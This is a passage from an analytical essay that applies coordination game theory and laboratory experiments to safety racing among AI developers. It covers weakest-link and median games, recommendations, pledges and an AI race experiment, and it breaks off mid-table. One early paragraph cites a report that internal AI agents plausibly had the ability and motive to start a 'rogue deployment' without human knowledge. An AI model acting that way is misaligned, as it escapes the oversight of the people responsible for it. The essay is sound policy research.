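The model also simplifies by fixing *g*, the speed of safety progress. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that uses computing power to produce safety knowledge, diverting it from either customers or capability research. In the baseline, diverting computing power from customers early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. If firms can raise *g* in this way, they might be able to leave the region where racing is stable. But if they share the results, each has a reason to leave the research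 to the other. Racing may also draw computing power away from safety research, which would lower *g* and make pacing harder to sustain.

Apart from the lag, firms in the model observe everything perfectly, including the hazard, each other's capabilities and the exact safety threshold. The assumption that they know the threshold is probably the least realistic, because researchers don't agree on how to measure whether safety work has kept up with an AI model. Two firms that put the threshold in different places could each believe the other was cheating. A published standard might give them a common threshold, though it could be the wrong one.

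The model also assumes that a hidden system is harmless until its developer deploys it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this, because METR concluded that AI agents in use inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. If internal systems are dangerous, a firm that cheats takes on the risk before it earns anything, which makes cheating less attractive. But its rival is exposed to the same risk without knowing it.

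Faster detection always helps pacing in this model, but not always in a related one. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers firms that cannot restart after stopping and that learn of a rival's stop after a random delay. The danger comes from advancing the technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped. Each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. If detection is slow enough, racing forever can be stable. If detection is fast and late payoffs meet a further condition, both firms eventually stop, and on average they overshoot by at most an amount proportional to the delay.

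In the same model, each firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop. Low trust leads to racing, while high trust makes it very likely that two rational firms won't race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are stable, and faster detection can do harm because a firm loses less by waiting for confirmation. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore destroy an agreement to stop immediately, and a further improvement can restore it.

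## Laboratory experiments: where groups settle and whether low effort lasts

In these models, whether rivals hold back together depends on what they expect of each other, but the models can't predict what real people would expect. Economists have tried to find out by paying people to play coordination games in the laboratory. In the best-known experiment, published by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil in 1990, undergraduates at Texas A&M University played the weakest-link game.

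### Large groups sink

People in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each could earn up to $1.30 in a round, but anyone who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Each group played ten rounds with the same members, and the experimenters announced the lowest effort after each round.

Crawford reports that 31% of the subjects chose 7 in the first round and only 2% chose 1. Two thirds chose something in between, so neither payoff dominance nor security describes well how people started. Effort then fell quickly. By the tenth round, 72% of the subjects had reached the lowest effort, and it was the most common choice in every group.

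To check whether the subjects chose low effort because they had misunderstood the game, the experimenters made effort free for some of the same groups, so that nobody could lose anything by choosing 7. This time 84% chose 7 immediately, and 96% had reached it by the fifth round. The subjects evidently understood what high effort could earn them.

The experimenters then brought back the original cost. Everyone had just spent several rounds in a group where nearly all the members chose 7, but within five rounds 84% of the subjects had dropped to the lowest effort, a faster collapse than the first. People who see others choose high effort when it costs nothing probably learn little about what those others will do when it costs something. For the same reason, a developer that runs a safety test it needed anyway gives its rivals little evidence that it would delay a product.

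The free rounds may also have given participants less reason for confidence than it seems. If each of 14 other people independently has a 96% chance of choosing 7, the chance that all of them do is only 56%. At the original cost, choosing 7 rather than 6 earns more on average only if that chance is above 50%, so a little more doubt about the others is enough to make 7 a worse choice than 6.

Van Huyck and colleagues attributed the coordination failure to strategic uncertainty. Some subjects found the highest effort too risky, and after that people responded to the results of earlier rounds. Payoff dominance therefore failed to predict where large groups end up. Security predicted this much better, although very few subjects chose the secure action at first.

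### The same people in pairs

Some of the subjects then played the same game in pairs, with the same payoffs. When partners stayed together, 90% of the subjects reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. They did this after effort had collapsed twice in the large group, so they hadn't simply learned to choose low numbers.

In a fixed pair, it can make sense for a player to lose money for a round to get their partner to choose a higher number. If both are choosing 1, a player who jumps to 7 loses $0.60 in that round. If the partner follows, the player then earns $0.60 more in every remaining round than if both had stayed at 1. In a group of 15, the player would have to persuade 14 people with the same sacrifice.

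Subjects who met a new partner each round did less well than the fixed pairs, and their efforts showed no clear trend. They had to coordinate with only one person at a time, but they could not build up cooperation with that person over several rounds. AI developers are closer to the fixed pairs in this respect, since the leading companies face the same few rivals year after year.

### How small slips become a lower standard

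Since 2% is about one person in every three groups, most groups must have started with a minimum above 1 and fallen to 1 later. If everyone had copied the first announced minimum, their group would have stayed there. Crawford attributes the decline to small differences in how people respond to the same news. Most subjects may aim for the last round's minimum, but a few go lower, and in the weakest-link game those few set the minimum that everyone sees next.

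Suppose everyone means to choose 4, but each person independently has a 10% chance of choosing 3 instead. The chance that the announced figure drops depends heavily on group size and on which figure the experimenters announce.

| Group | Figure that sets everyone's pay | Chance that it drops to 3 | What happened in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people | Lowest effort | 79% | Effort fell to the bottom |
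| Fixed pair | Lowest effort | 19% | Most reached the top |
| 9 people | Middle (median) effort | 0.1% | Groups stayed where they began |

In the large group, the next round starts from 3, and the minimum can fall again in the same way. One person who chooses 5 by mistake doesn't raise the minimum, so nothing offsets the decline.

In a few large-group sessions, the experimenters also announced everyone's choice instead of only the lowest. According to Crawford, this seemed to make little difference. Showing people that most of the group is still trying doesn't help much if one person can spoil the result. An industry report showing that nine out of ten companies test thoroughly might also do little if the tenth can cause a disaster.

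### The first median becomes the norm

The last row of the table comes from the experiments that van Huyck and colleagues published in 1991. Groups of nine again chose efforts from 1 to 7, but pay now depended on the group's median, the effort of the fifth-highest person. In the main version, each person's pay in dollars was

0.10 × median − 0.05 × (distance from the median)² + 0.60

Everyone earned $1.00 if all chose 4 and $1.30 if all chose 7. From a common effort of 4, a person who moved alone to 5 would lose 5 cents, and one who moved alone to 7 would lose 45 cents. Neither move would change the median, because at least five people have to move to change it.

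The first-round median varied from group to group, but in every group it predicted where people would end up. Apart from three minor exceptions, they all converged on it completely within five or ten rounds. None of the six groups that played the main version ended at the best outcome. The first-round median lasted even though it had come about more or less by accident and everyone in the group would have earned more at a higher one. This is probably the closest laboratory equivalent to an early public figure becoming an industry norm.

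This median showed what people had just done at their own expense, while an announced standard can be based on what companies say they will do. The experiment therefore shows how well a norm can persist once people are following it, but not that an announcement alone would start one.

Two other versions changed people's first choices. In one, anyone who missed the median earned nothing, and 52% chose 7 in the first round, compared with 15% in the main version. A likely reason is that the main version rewards hedging. Someone who thinks the median might be 4 or 7 can choose 5 or 6 and not miss by much, but this doesn't help if only an exact match pays. In the other version, a higher median brought no extra pay, and 41% chose 4, the middle number. Many people seem to have used it as a focal point because they had nothing else to guide them.

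If this carries over to safety standards, giving partial credit for coming close could encourage companies to aim for the middle. A strict pass-or-fail rule might produce a more ambitious standard, but companies that guessed wrong would lose more.

### Does history do the work?

Al-Ubaydli points out that a low result can last for reasons other than precedent. A group of very cautious people may produce a low median in the first round and in later rounds because they remain cautious. They would return to this bad outcome from any starting point, so their past isn't what keeps them there.

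The objection is reasonable, because nobody assigned the first medians at random. It is weaker in the main median game than in a stag hunt, since the penalty for being one step too high is the same as for being one step too low, so a cautious person who expects last round's median to come up again should choose it. Still, to be sure that history matters, an experimenter would have to give similar groups different histories, as some later experiments do.

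Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) auctioned places in the median game, which gave subjects information about one another before they played. In each round, eighteen people bid for nine places, and the experimenters announced the price before the nine winners made their choices. In all eight groups, the price rose to a level that bidders could earn back only at the highest effort. The players then reached that effort within three to five rounds.

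The payoffs explain why a price could do this. If everyone chooses 6, each person earns $1.20, so somebody who pays $1.25 for a place must expect a median of 7, and the others can infer this from the price. The auction also gives the places to the most optimistic people, but Crawford argues that this alone would not have produced such good results.

In later experiments, giving players the option to wait similarly made good outcomes significantly more common. Players could choose low effort immediately or wait and decide later. Someone who intends to choose low effort has no reason to wait, so a player who waits is probably hoping for high effort.

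AI companies spend billions on chips, but rivals learn little from this spending about how careful a company means to be. Bidders in the experiment's auction could recover a high price only if the whole group did well, whereas an AI company can also hope to recover its spending by getting ahead of everybody else.

### Changing the cost of effort

Goeree and Holt tested whether the cost of effort matters, using pairs of people who changed partners each round. Each person chose an amount between $1.10 and $1.70, received the lower of the pair's two choices, and paid a fixed share of the amount they chose as the cost of effort.

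When the share was 25%, average choices ended up near $1.60, and when it was 75% they ended up near $1.25. In both cases, any amount was stable if everyone chose it. Payoff dominance predicts $1.70 in both cases and the maximin rule predicts $1.10, while Goeree and Holt's own theory, in which players make mistakes, predicts a difference much like the one they found. Cheaper safety testing could therefore raise standards among developers even if the same outcomes remained stable.

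Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, varied how much players lost by choosing wrongly, but kept constant how confident a player had to be in the other's cooperation for the risky action to be worthwhile. In every game, the good outcome paid each player 45 and a player who tried for it alone got nothing, while the payoffs for the safe action differed between games.

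| | Safe action, partner tries for the good outcome | Safe action, partner also plays safe | Confidence needed to try | Loss from trying alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives | 35 | 40 | 80% | 40 |
| Weak incentives | 42 | 12 | 80% | 12 |

More than half of the subjects tried for the good outcome at the start of both games. After 75 rounds with changing partners, only about one in twenty still did so in the game with strong incentives, compared with more than four in ten in the game with weak ones. People learn to avoid mistakes faster when the penalty is larger, and here that led them to the worse outcome more quickly. Raising the stakes for everyone may therefore worsen the outcome if the group starts with little trust.

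*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, by Pedro Dal Bó, Guillaume Fréchette and Jeongbin Kim, examines eight earlier stag hunt experiments and a new one. People also tried for the good outcome more often when they needed less confidence to do so. But sometimes most people chose the good action when it wasn't risk-dominant, and sometimes most avoided it when it was. This suggests that for the two developers in the original example, who needed to be 71% sure of each other, mutual speed is the more likely result but not a certain one.

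### How common is failure?

In *When and Why?* (2007), a survey of the laboratory evidence, Giovanna Devetag and Andreas Ortmann dispute the common view that people usually fail to coordinate, and conclude that failure is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. The famous early results came from rather difficult conditions: large groups played a few rounds, effort cost half of what it could earn, and each step up in effort was large.

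Easier conditions help groups coordinate. Groups of three coordinate better than groups of six. When players could choose from finer steps, some groups of seven in the median game gradually moved towards the best outcome, because each small attempt cost them little. More rounds also make an attempt less costly, because players have more time to earn back a loss.

The survey is a useful correction, but it doesn't show that AI developers are safe from coordination failure. It helps that there are few leading developers and that they interact repeatedly. But a company releases a major model a few times a year at most. Delaying a release for several months to see whether others follow is also expensive, whereas choosing 5 instead of 4 in the laboratory cost a student a few cents. The survey also covers only games in which the good outcome is stable, so it gives no reason for optimism if developers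 are in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Paying people to leave a low norm

Brandts and Cooper (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, studied groups that had already failed. Four "employees" of an imaginary firm each worked 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. Each received

200 − 5 × (own hours) + bonus rate × (lowest hours in the firm)

During the first ten rounds the bonus rate was 6. At that rate, an employee who moved from 0 hours to 10 would gain only 10 if all the others did the same, and lose 50 if anyone didn't. Most firms ended up at or near the lowest effort level. The experimenters then raised the bonus rate to 8, 10 or 14.

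Raising the bonus rate helped many firms recover, but large increases worked no better than small ones. This is surprising because a large increase changes the incentives much more. If employees choose independently between two levels of effort, at a bonus rate of 6 they must be 94% confident that each of the other three will work harder before doing so earns them more. A rate of 8 lowers this threshold to 85%, and a rate of 14 lowers it to 71%.

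Perhaps much of the effect came from the change itself. Everyone in the firm learned of it at the same time and had a reason to think the others might try again, so it may have served as a public signal as well as a payment. If so, a modest new incentive for AI safety, such as a preference for well-tested models in government contracts, might do more than its cash value suggests, provided the announcement reaches all the developers at once.

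Lowering the bonus also had little effect once employees had coordinated on longer hours. In the 1990 experiment, by contrast, high effort collapsed as soon as it stopped being free, but those groups were about four times as large, which made them much more fragile. The employees had also paid for their effort throughout, so each had seen that the others would work hard even when it cost them money.

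### Growing a group slowly

A large group can sometimes avoid the collapse if it starts small and grows slowly. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, began with two people playing the weakest-link game and gradually added others until there were twelve. Groups that had twelve members from the start fell to low effort, as in the earlier experiments. Several of the groups that grew slowly kept their effort well above the minimum, though in others effort collapsed as they grew.

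Slow growth worked when newcomers had seen the group's earlier results before joining, and did little when they hadn't. This partly answers Al-Ubaydli. The newcomers were the same kind of people in both cases and differed only in what they knew of the group's past, so caution as a fixed trait can't easily explain the difference in results.

A few careful developers could in principle establish a standard that later entrants learn from their record. But Weber controlled how fast his groups grew, whereas nobody controls how quickly companies enter the AI industry. Newcomers would also have to believe that the developers' record is accurate, while Weber's subjects had no reason to doubt the record they saw.

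### Choosing partners

Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2016), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, let people choose whom to play with. Each person's pay depended on the lowest effort among their partners and rose with the number of partners. Groups of 8 and of 24 both reached the highest effort. Their members' total gains were 40% to 60% higher than in groups where everybody had to play with everybody else.

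Exclusion caused the difference. In the early rounds, people who chose high efforts dropped those who chose low ones. The people they dropped lost money, soon raised their own efforts, and got their partners back. This worked as well in the group of 24 as in the group of 8, although ordinary weakest-link groups collapse at far smaller sizes than 24.

AI developers could exclude a careless rival from some things, such as shared safety research, and large customers could refuse to buy from it. In the experiment, however, exclusion also protected the people who did the excluding, because the careless player's effort no longer affected their pay. Excluding a rival wouldn't protect a developer from a catastrophe that the rival caused. It could only threaten the rival with lost business, and that threat would have to outweigh whatever the rival gained by being fast.

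Cheap disclosure can also help. In a further experiment, people stuck at low effort could pay to show their own choice to the rest of the group. Half of the groups escaped when this was cheap, but none did when it was expensive. The people who moved first and showed it tended to be those the experimenters had separately classed as farsighted. Announcing everybody's choices had earlier done little for groups of 14 to 16, so disclosure may matter most when somebody uses it deliberately to lead.

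Competition between groups can raise effort when it rewards the group whose minimum effort is higher. In one experiment, experimenters paid only that group, and coordination was more efficient overall than when each group played alone. A contest to release the most capable AI model differs because it rewards capability rather than minimum effort.

### Students and companies

A subject in the 1990 experiment could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session. That was enough to make a student pay attention, but far less than the billions a company could lose on a decision. Higher stakes wouldn't necessarily make companies coordinate better. In stag hunt experiments by Battalio and colleagues, stronger incentives pushed people more firmly towards the safe choice, and the same could be true of executives.

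Companies have advantages that the students lacked. They can talk, sign contracts and study their rivals for months before deciding, and several people usually have to approve a major decision. They also face problems that the experimenters had removed. Every student knew the payoffs exactly and learned the lowest effort after each round, and no student could win a prize by leaving the others behind. The experiments therefore show that doubt about other people is enough to ruin a good outcome, even among people with no reason to cheat. But we can't tell from them how much of the hurry among AI developers comes from that doubt rather than from the prize for getting ahead.

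The percentages are unlikely to carry over to companies, since they varied widely even between versions of the same game. Comparisons between versions are safer to use. The clearest is that small groups do better than large ones, but applying this to AI requires deciding who belongs to the group. If only two or three developers could cause a catastrophe, they resemble the groups that usually succeeded. If the group also includes every company that can copy their methods a year later, it may be as large as those that settled at the lowest effort.

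## Laboratory experiments: messages, recommendations, leaders and pledges

In most of the experiments described so far, players had to guess without help what the others would do. Other experimenters have added an announcement to the same games, ranging from a suggestion on a sheet of paper to a promise that gradually becomes binding. Most of these announcements gave the players no new information about the game, so any effect had to come from a change in what they expected of one another.

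### A suggestion from outside

The simplest kind of announcement comes from somebody with no stake in the game. In *Credible assignments in coordination games* (1992), van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio had pairs play a game with three stable outcomes, which both players ranked in the same order. Before each round, the experimenters projected a recommended action on the wall and read it aloud, but players were free to ignore it. When the experimenters recommended the best outcome, 98% of pairs reached it, according to *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2011).

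That test was fairly easy. Following a recommendation makes sense only if the other player is likely enough to follow it too, and the best outcome in that game needed less confidence in the other player than either of the alternatives. The stag hunt between two developers is harder, because care, the better outcome, needs 71% confidence in the rival and speed needs only 29%. Bangun, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2006) tested a game with this kind of conflict in *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game*. Without a recommendation, most people failed to reach the better outcome, but more than 90% of pairs reached it after receiving one.

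Brandts and Macleod, in *Equilibrium selection in experimental games with recommended play*, found that people's responses to a suggestion also depended on payoffs that nobody would receive if both players followed it. People apparently considered what would happen to them if the other player ignored the suggestion. A recommendation to be careful should therefore work better if a developer would lose little by being the only careful one.

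### The same words, read aloud

Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit tested a recommendation in larger groups, of five people each. The groups played a weakest-link game for 15 rounds. In each round, every player chose an effort from 1.1 to 1.7, at a cost of half the number chosen. After the fifth round, everyone received a sheet recommending 1.7 and explaining that each person would earn $0.85 per round if all five chose it. In some sessions, an experimenter also read the sheet aloud. Some groups kept the same members throughout, while in other sessions the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round.

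| Share of rounds in which all five chose 1.7 | Same group throughout | New group each round |
|---|---|---|
| Before any recommendation | 1% | 0% |
| Recommendation on paper | 56% | 8% |
| Recommendation on paper and read aloud | 88% | 5% |

Everyone who got the sheet knew that the others had the same one, so it was already a public signal. Reading it aloud still made a large difference in the fixed groups. With the sheet alone, 22% of rounds ended with a minimum of 1.1 or 1.2, whereas no group that heard it read aloud had a minimum below 1.6 afterwards. The samples were small, with eight groups that got only the sheet and seven that heard it read aloud.

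The experimenters also paid people to predict the average choice in the next round. In fixed groups, 17% predicted 1.7 before the recommendation, 63% after receiving it on paper and 83% after also hearing it. The difference between 63% and 83% isn't statistically significant, although the difference in behaviour is. Small changes in confidence can matter a lot because of the threshold described earlier. When effort costs half of what it can earn, a member of a group of five must be about 84% sure that each of the others will make the effort.

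In the reshuffled groups, effort rose after the recommendation and then declined again. A few holdouts do much more damage when they move between groups. Suppose three of the 20 people in a session always choose 1.1. If the groups are fixed, at least one of the four has no holdout, and members of the others can keep choosing high numbers for a while to win the holdouts over. If the groups change every round, each of the other 17 people has a 53% chance of being grouped with at least one holdout, which makes 1.1 a better choice than 1.7 for all 17.

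Money did help the reshuffled groups. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit offered each player another 50 cents whenever all five chose 1.7, which lowered the chance of success a player needed from 50% to 27%. The minimum was then 1.6 or 1.7 in 66% of rounds and never fell to 1.1. In a trial with 15 people, they announced the bonus only on paper, and it worked no better than a recommendation. The trial was very small, but its result fits the earlier suggestion that a bonus works partly as a public signal.

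In *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency* (2009), Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher replaced the experimenter's recommendation with advice from earlier players. Groups of eight played ten rounds, and each player then wrote advice for their successor. In one version, newcomers saw only their own predecessor's advice. In another, they all saw all the predecessors' advice, and in a third the experimenters also read it aloud. According to Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, the advice could bring groups to the best outcome only in the third version.

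Advisers also received a payment equal to their successors' earnings, so they had a reason to be honest, but not necessarily optimistic. Someone who had just watched effort collapse might sincerely recommend the lowest number, and a newcomer who heard eight such recommendations would be wise to follow them. Publicly discussing a failed safety pledge could discourage a second attempt in the same way.

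Common knowledge seems to matter less in pairs. Bangun and colleagues found that their recommendation worked whether it was common knowledge or almost common knowledge. In *You Better Play 7*, Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2013) found that advice to choose the highest effort helped even when both players simply knew the advice, the weakest condition they tried. They were surprised that the advice sometimes worked better when players were told only that the other player knew it too than when it was full common knowledge.

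Group size probably explains some of the difference. If each person has a 5% chance of missing or ignoring the advice, a player with one partner faces a 5% risk that someone else won't follow it, but a player with seven partners faces a 30% risk. A private understanding might therefore be enough for two companies, while eight would need something more like a joint public announcement.

### Messages between players

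Players can also make announcements themselves. Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1992), in *Communication in coordination games*, let pairs send messages before playing a stag hunt. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, report that messages from one player made the better outcome somewhat more common, and messages from both players guaranteed it.

A likely reason is that a one-way message reassures only the listener. The speaker hears nothing back and may doubt that the listener believed it. Similarly, a developer that announces a pause on its own still doesn't know what its rivals intend.

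Blume and Ortmann then tested messages in groups of nine, using the payoffs from the 1990 weakest-link experiment. Before each of eight rounds, every player announced a number from 1 to 7, and a screen showed how many players had announced each number. After choosing, players learned only the lowest choice, so they couldn't tell who had broken their word.

The messages made no difference to effort in the first round, when about 80% of people chose 7 with or without them. But in three of the four sessions without messages, one person chose 1, and the others soon lowered their efforts. By the end, most players were choosing 7 in six of the eight sessions with messages and in none of the four without. One low choice is enough to reduce everyone's earnings in a weakest-link game, however, and only one session had all nine people choosing 7 in every round. Average earnings still rose from about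 $4.40 per person without messages to $7.60 with them, out of a possible $10.40.

If everyone had chosen 1 throughout, each person would have earned $5.60. Groups without messages earned less because people wasted effort as choices fell. In one session with messages, people earned an average of $3.90, less than in any session without them. People who believe announcements can lose money if the announcements keep hopes up but effort still falls.

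Most players told the truth, and in the first round 86% of those who announced 7 went on to choose it. But if all nine players announce 7 and each independently has an 86% chance of keeping their word, a player has only a 30% chance that the other eight all will, which is below the 50% needed to make 7 a better choice than 6. The messages therefore weren't reliable enough to justify the highest effort in a single round, so repetition must have contributed to the groups' success. Half of the players changed their message at least once, and Blume and Ortmann suggest the players may have been using their messages to negotiate.

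In one of the two sessions that failed, effort fell to the lowest level, and in the other it settled at around 4 or 5. Many people in these sessions announced 7 but chose less. A few announced 1 and then chose it, perhaps because they didn't want to mislead anyone. Once effort starts to fall, promises of high effort may become a poor guide to what people will choose.

These experiments also bear on Aumann's objection that a player who means to play safe will promise cooperation anyway. In the weakest-link game, a player who plans to choose 4 earns $1.00 whether the others choose 4 or 7, so they lose no money by announcing 7. In the median game, a player who plans to choose 4 earns $1.05 if the median is 5 but only $0.85 if it is 7, which is a reason not to talk the others into 7. If the objection were decisive, messages should have worked in the median game and failed in the weakest-link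 game.

Messages worked in both games. In the median game, they raised the share of people who chose 7 in the first round from 29% to 54%. By the end, most players were choosing 7 in seven of eight sessions with messages, compared with two of eight without. The effect at the end was larger in the weakest-link game. People seem to trust one another's stated intentions more than Aumann's argument implies, at least when nobody can win by beating the others. Developers competing for customers have a stronger reason to mislead than these players did.

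### When one player leads

In *It's what you say and not what you pay*, Brandts and Cooper (2007) studied imaginary firms stuck at low effort. Managers could pay their four employees a bonus for coordinating, talk to them directly, or do both. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit report that both methods helped, but talking worked better. The AI industry has no manager, although a government or a respected researcher might be able to play a similar role.

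The experiment closest to one developer setting an example is *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, by Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt (2013). In groups of four, one person publicly chose an effort level before the other three chose theirs. Leadership helped a good number of groups, but in most groups effort stayed low despite the leader's attempts to raise it. Leaders who had volunteered did no better than leaders picked at random.

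This is disappointing compared with Varian's result for the weakest link, where a visible first move secures the best stable outcome. But Varian's first mover had only one follower, who could safely match the first move, while three followers still have to guess about one another. If effort costs half of what it can earn, a member of a leaderless group of four must be at least 79% sure that each of the other three will choose high effort for it to be worth doing the same. After a leader has visibly chosen high effort, a follower must still be at least 71% sure of each of the other two. An AI company that slows down could therefore have more influence on a single close rival than on an industry with several.

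Followers apparently responded no differently to leaders who volunteered, which is also a little surprising, because volunteering ought to suggest that a leader is serious. Perhaps followers cared more about whether the others would respond than about the leader's character.

### Promises that become binding

A leader who moves first commits to an effort all at once. Avoyan and Ramos (2023), in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, let players of a weakest-link game commit more gradually. Each player posted an intended effort and could revise it before a deadline, but only at random times. Players then had to play the effort they had posted at the deadline.

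Under this rule, a player can offer high effort early without risking much. With the payoffs of the 1990 experiment, a player stuck at 7 while another stays at 1 earns $0.60 less than by choosing 1. If the player has an 80% chance of being able to withdraw in time, the expected loss is only $0.12. As the deadline approaches, a posted number becomes harder to withdraw, so the others have more reason to believe and match it. In theory, the only outcome left is then that everyone chooses the highest effort. In the experiment on this rule, players earned significantly more than with several forms of non-binding talk.

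Developers could try something similar by pausing for a few weeks at a time and extending the pause only if their rivals had paused too. This would be hard to do with a decision that can't easily be reversed. For example, if a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), rivals can keep copies.

Besides committing to an action, people can make an intention believable by paying to take part. In the auction described earlier, the price people paid to play helped others predict their choices. Van Huyck and colleagues called this tacit communication, because nobody had to say anything. According to Blume and Ortmann, Cachon and Camerer (1996) found that a fixed fee for taking part also led people to the best outcome. One explanation is that people avoid choices that would leave them with a loss after paying the fee, and expect others to do the same.

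### Pledges when free riding pays

Climate researchers have tested pledges in a different kind of game. In a standard public goods game, everyone's contributions add up, and each person would rather let the others pay. Suppose four people have $10 each, and every dollar that one of them contributes pays $0.50 to all four. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with $20, compared with $10 if nobody contributes. But a contributor gets back only $0.50 of each dollar, so each person does better by keeping the money, even when confident that the others will contribute. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma with more players, unlike the weakest-link game.

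Experimenters have still found that recommendations can help in public goods games. In *Credible assignments can improve efficiency in laboratory public goods games*, Seely, Van Huyck and Battalio (2005) used a non-binding message that every player received. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit report that such messages increased contributions and reduced free riding. But Seely, Van Huyck and Battalio found it hard to get groups of four to follow a recommendation that would produce the best outcome for the group.

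*An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested the approach of the Paris climate agreement, in which countries set their own targets and then review one another's. Players chose a target for their group, pledged individual contributions, and then decided how much to contribute. Adding a review process led groups to set higher targets and pledge more, but had little effect on how much they contributed.

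If AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, reviews of their published safety commitments might likewise make the commitments more impressive without making the developers much more careful. The result is less discouraging if the developers are in a stag hunt or a weakest-link game, where a promise of care is self-committing.

Being able to see who has complied may also matter more in that case. Players in Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit's experiment could see every choice in their group after each round, although not who had made it, while those in Blume and Ortmann's saw only the lowest. Groups succeeded more often in the first experiment, but they were also smaller and the recommendation came from an experimenter, so the comparison can't show how much visibility contributed. Barrett and Dannenberg's result suggests that when people gain by breaking a promise, scrutiny isn't enough unless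 someone can also make the offender worse off.

### How strongly a public number pulls

A public report may only estimate how much care is needed, without recommending what to do. Morris and Shin's theory predicts that people who want to match one another will rely on such an estimate more than its accuracy justifies. Cornand and Heinemann (2014) tested this in *Measuring agents' reaction to private and public information in games with strategic complementarities*. Players received a shared hint and a private hint about an unknown number, and earned more the closer their choices were to that number and to each other. They gave the shared hint more weight than the private one, but less than the theory predicts. Their behaviour fitted a model in which people think no more than about two steps ahead.

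The difference can be large. In the earlier example, a public report indicated three months of testing and private research indicated six, and a developer that cared mostly about matching others tested for less than 3.3 months. If the same developer assumes that its rivals simply average the two sources, it tests for 3.8 months. That is still well below the 4.5 months that the evidence supports, but the mistaken report does less harm. In Morris and Shin's model, when developers reason this shallowly, a more accurate public report never moves their choices further from the right level.

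### A deliberately low standard

Nearly all of the successful recommendations described here pointed to the best outcome. No published experiment appears to have recommended a deliberately low effort level, such as 3 out of 7, to a large weakest-link group and checked whether the group stayed there. Such an experiment would most closely test the worry that an early, undemanding safety benchmark could become the industry's lasting norm.

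Experiments with pairs give some reason to think that people would resist a recommended low standard. Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio also recommended outcomes that were worse for both players, and fewer people followed those recommendations. Kuang and colleagues (2007) note that, under standard theory, non-binding advice should work only when it agrees with the players' own interests. Pairs can usually reach something better than a low standard fairly easily.

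In a large group, following a low recommendation may well be in a player's interest, because high effort is risky. The effect would then depend on what the group would have done without the recommendation. A recommendation of 3 might keep a group of 15 from falling to 1, but it might also keep a group of three from reaching 7. In the median game, a mediocre starting point could last for many rounds, but it came from the players' own choices. People might treat a number from outside as less binding, or as more binding if it came from somebody they respected.

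Who proposes the number could also matter. The experimenters who made these recommendations gained nothing from a low number, while AI companies often help write the standards that will apply to them. Their rivals might distrust a low standard for that reason, or might welcome the excuse to adopt it.

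## Experiments that simulate an AI race with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports an experiment in which people play a version of the imitation model described earlier, where developers race in pairs. Unlike in the weakest-link and median games, a player can win a prize by leaving the other behind, as AI developers may hope to do.

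### How the race worked

The experimenters recruited people online and paired them at random. Each person played a company in a technological race, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move took a player one step forward, while an Unsafe move took them 1.5 steps and earned 1.4 points more, whatever the rival did. The race had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had taken more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

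Unsafe moves also raised a player's risk of a "personal setback", which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer one. The risk was the share of the player's own moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. With a maximum of 60%, someone who chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine had a 20% risk. Players saw each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk, but couldn't communicate.

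### The planned tests found nothing

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses, putting them on record before collecting the data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, which they measured by offering a choice of six gambles, to predict how often participants chose Unsafe.

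The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble didn't predict what they did in the race. With samples this size, the experiment would probably have detected a gap of ten percentage points between the groups, but could easily have missed a gap of three.

The experimenters added the 10% group after seeing these results, and people in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other two groups (which one caption in the paper reverses) is barely statistically significant in a simple comparison, and it isn't significant in regressions that account for players' backgrounds and partners' influence on each other. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group, so the difference may not be due to the level of danger.

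### Copying the rival

The paper's main findings come from exploratory analyses, in which the researchers looked for patterns after the planned tests had failed. Such patterns are more likely to be flukes, so they need to be confirmed in a second experiment. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

The clearest pattern is that people tended to copy their rival's last move. If a player had just chosen Safe and the race was level, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe (the coefficient is 0.607, and *e*^0.607 ≈ 1.8). This would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

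The effect of being ahead or behind is less clear. The table combines coefficients from the paper's fullest regression, and some of the differences it shows are small enough to be due to chance.

| Moves in the last round | Odds of Unsafe in a level race, compared with the first row | Change in the odds for each step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 1 | −26% |
| Only the rival Unsafe | 1.8 | −8% |
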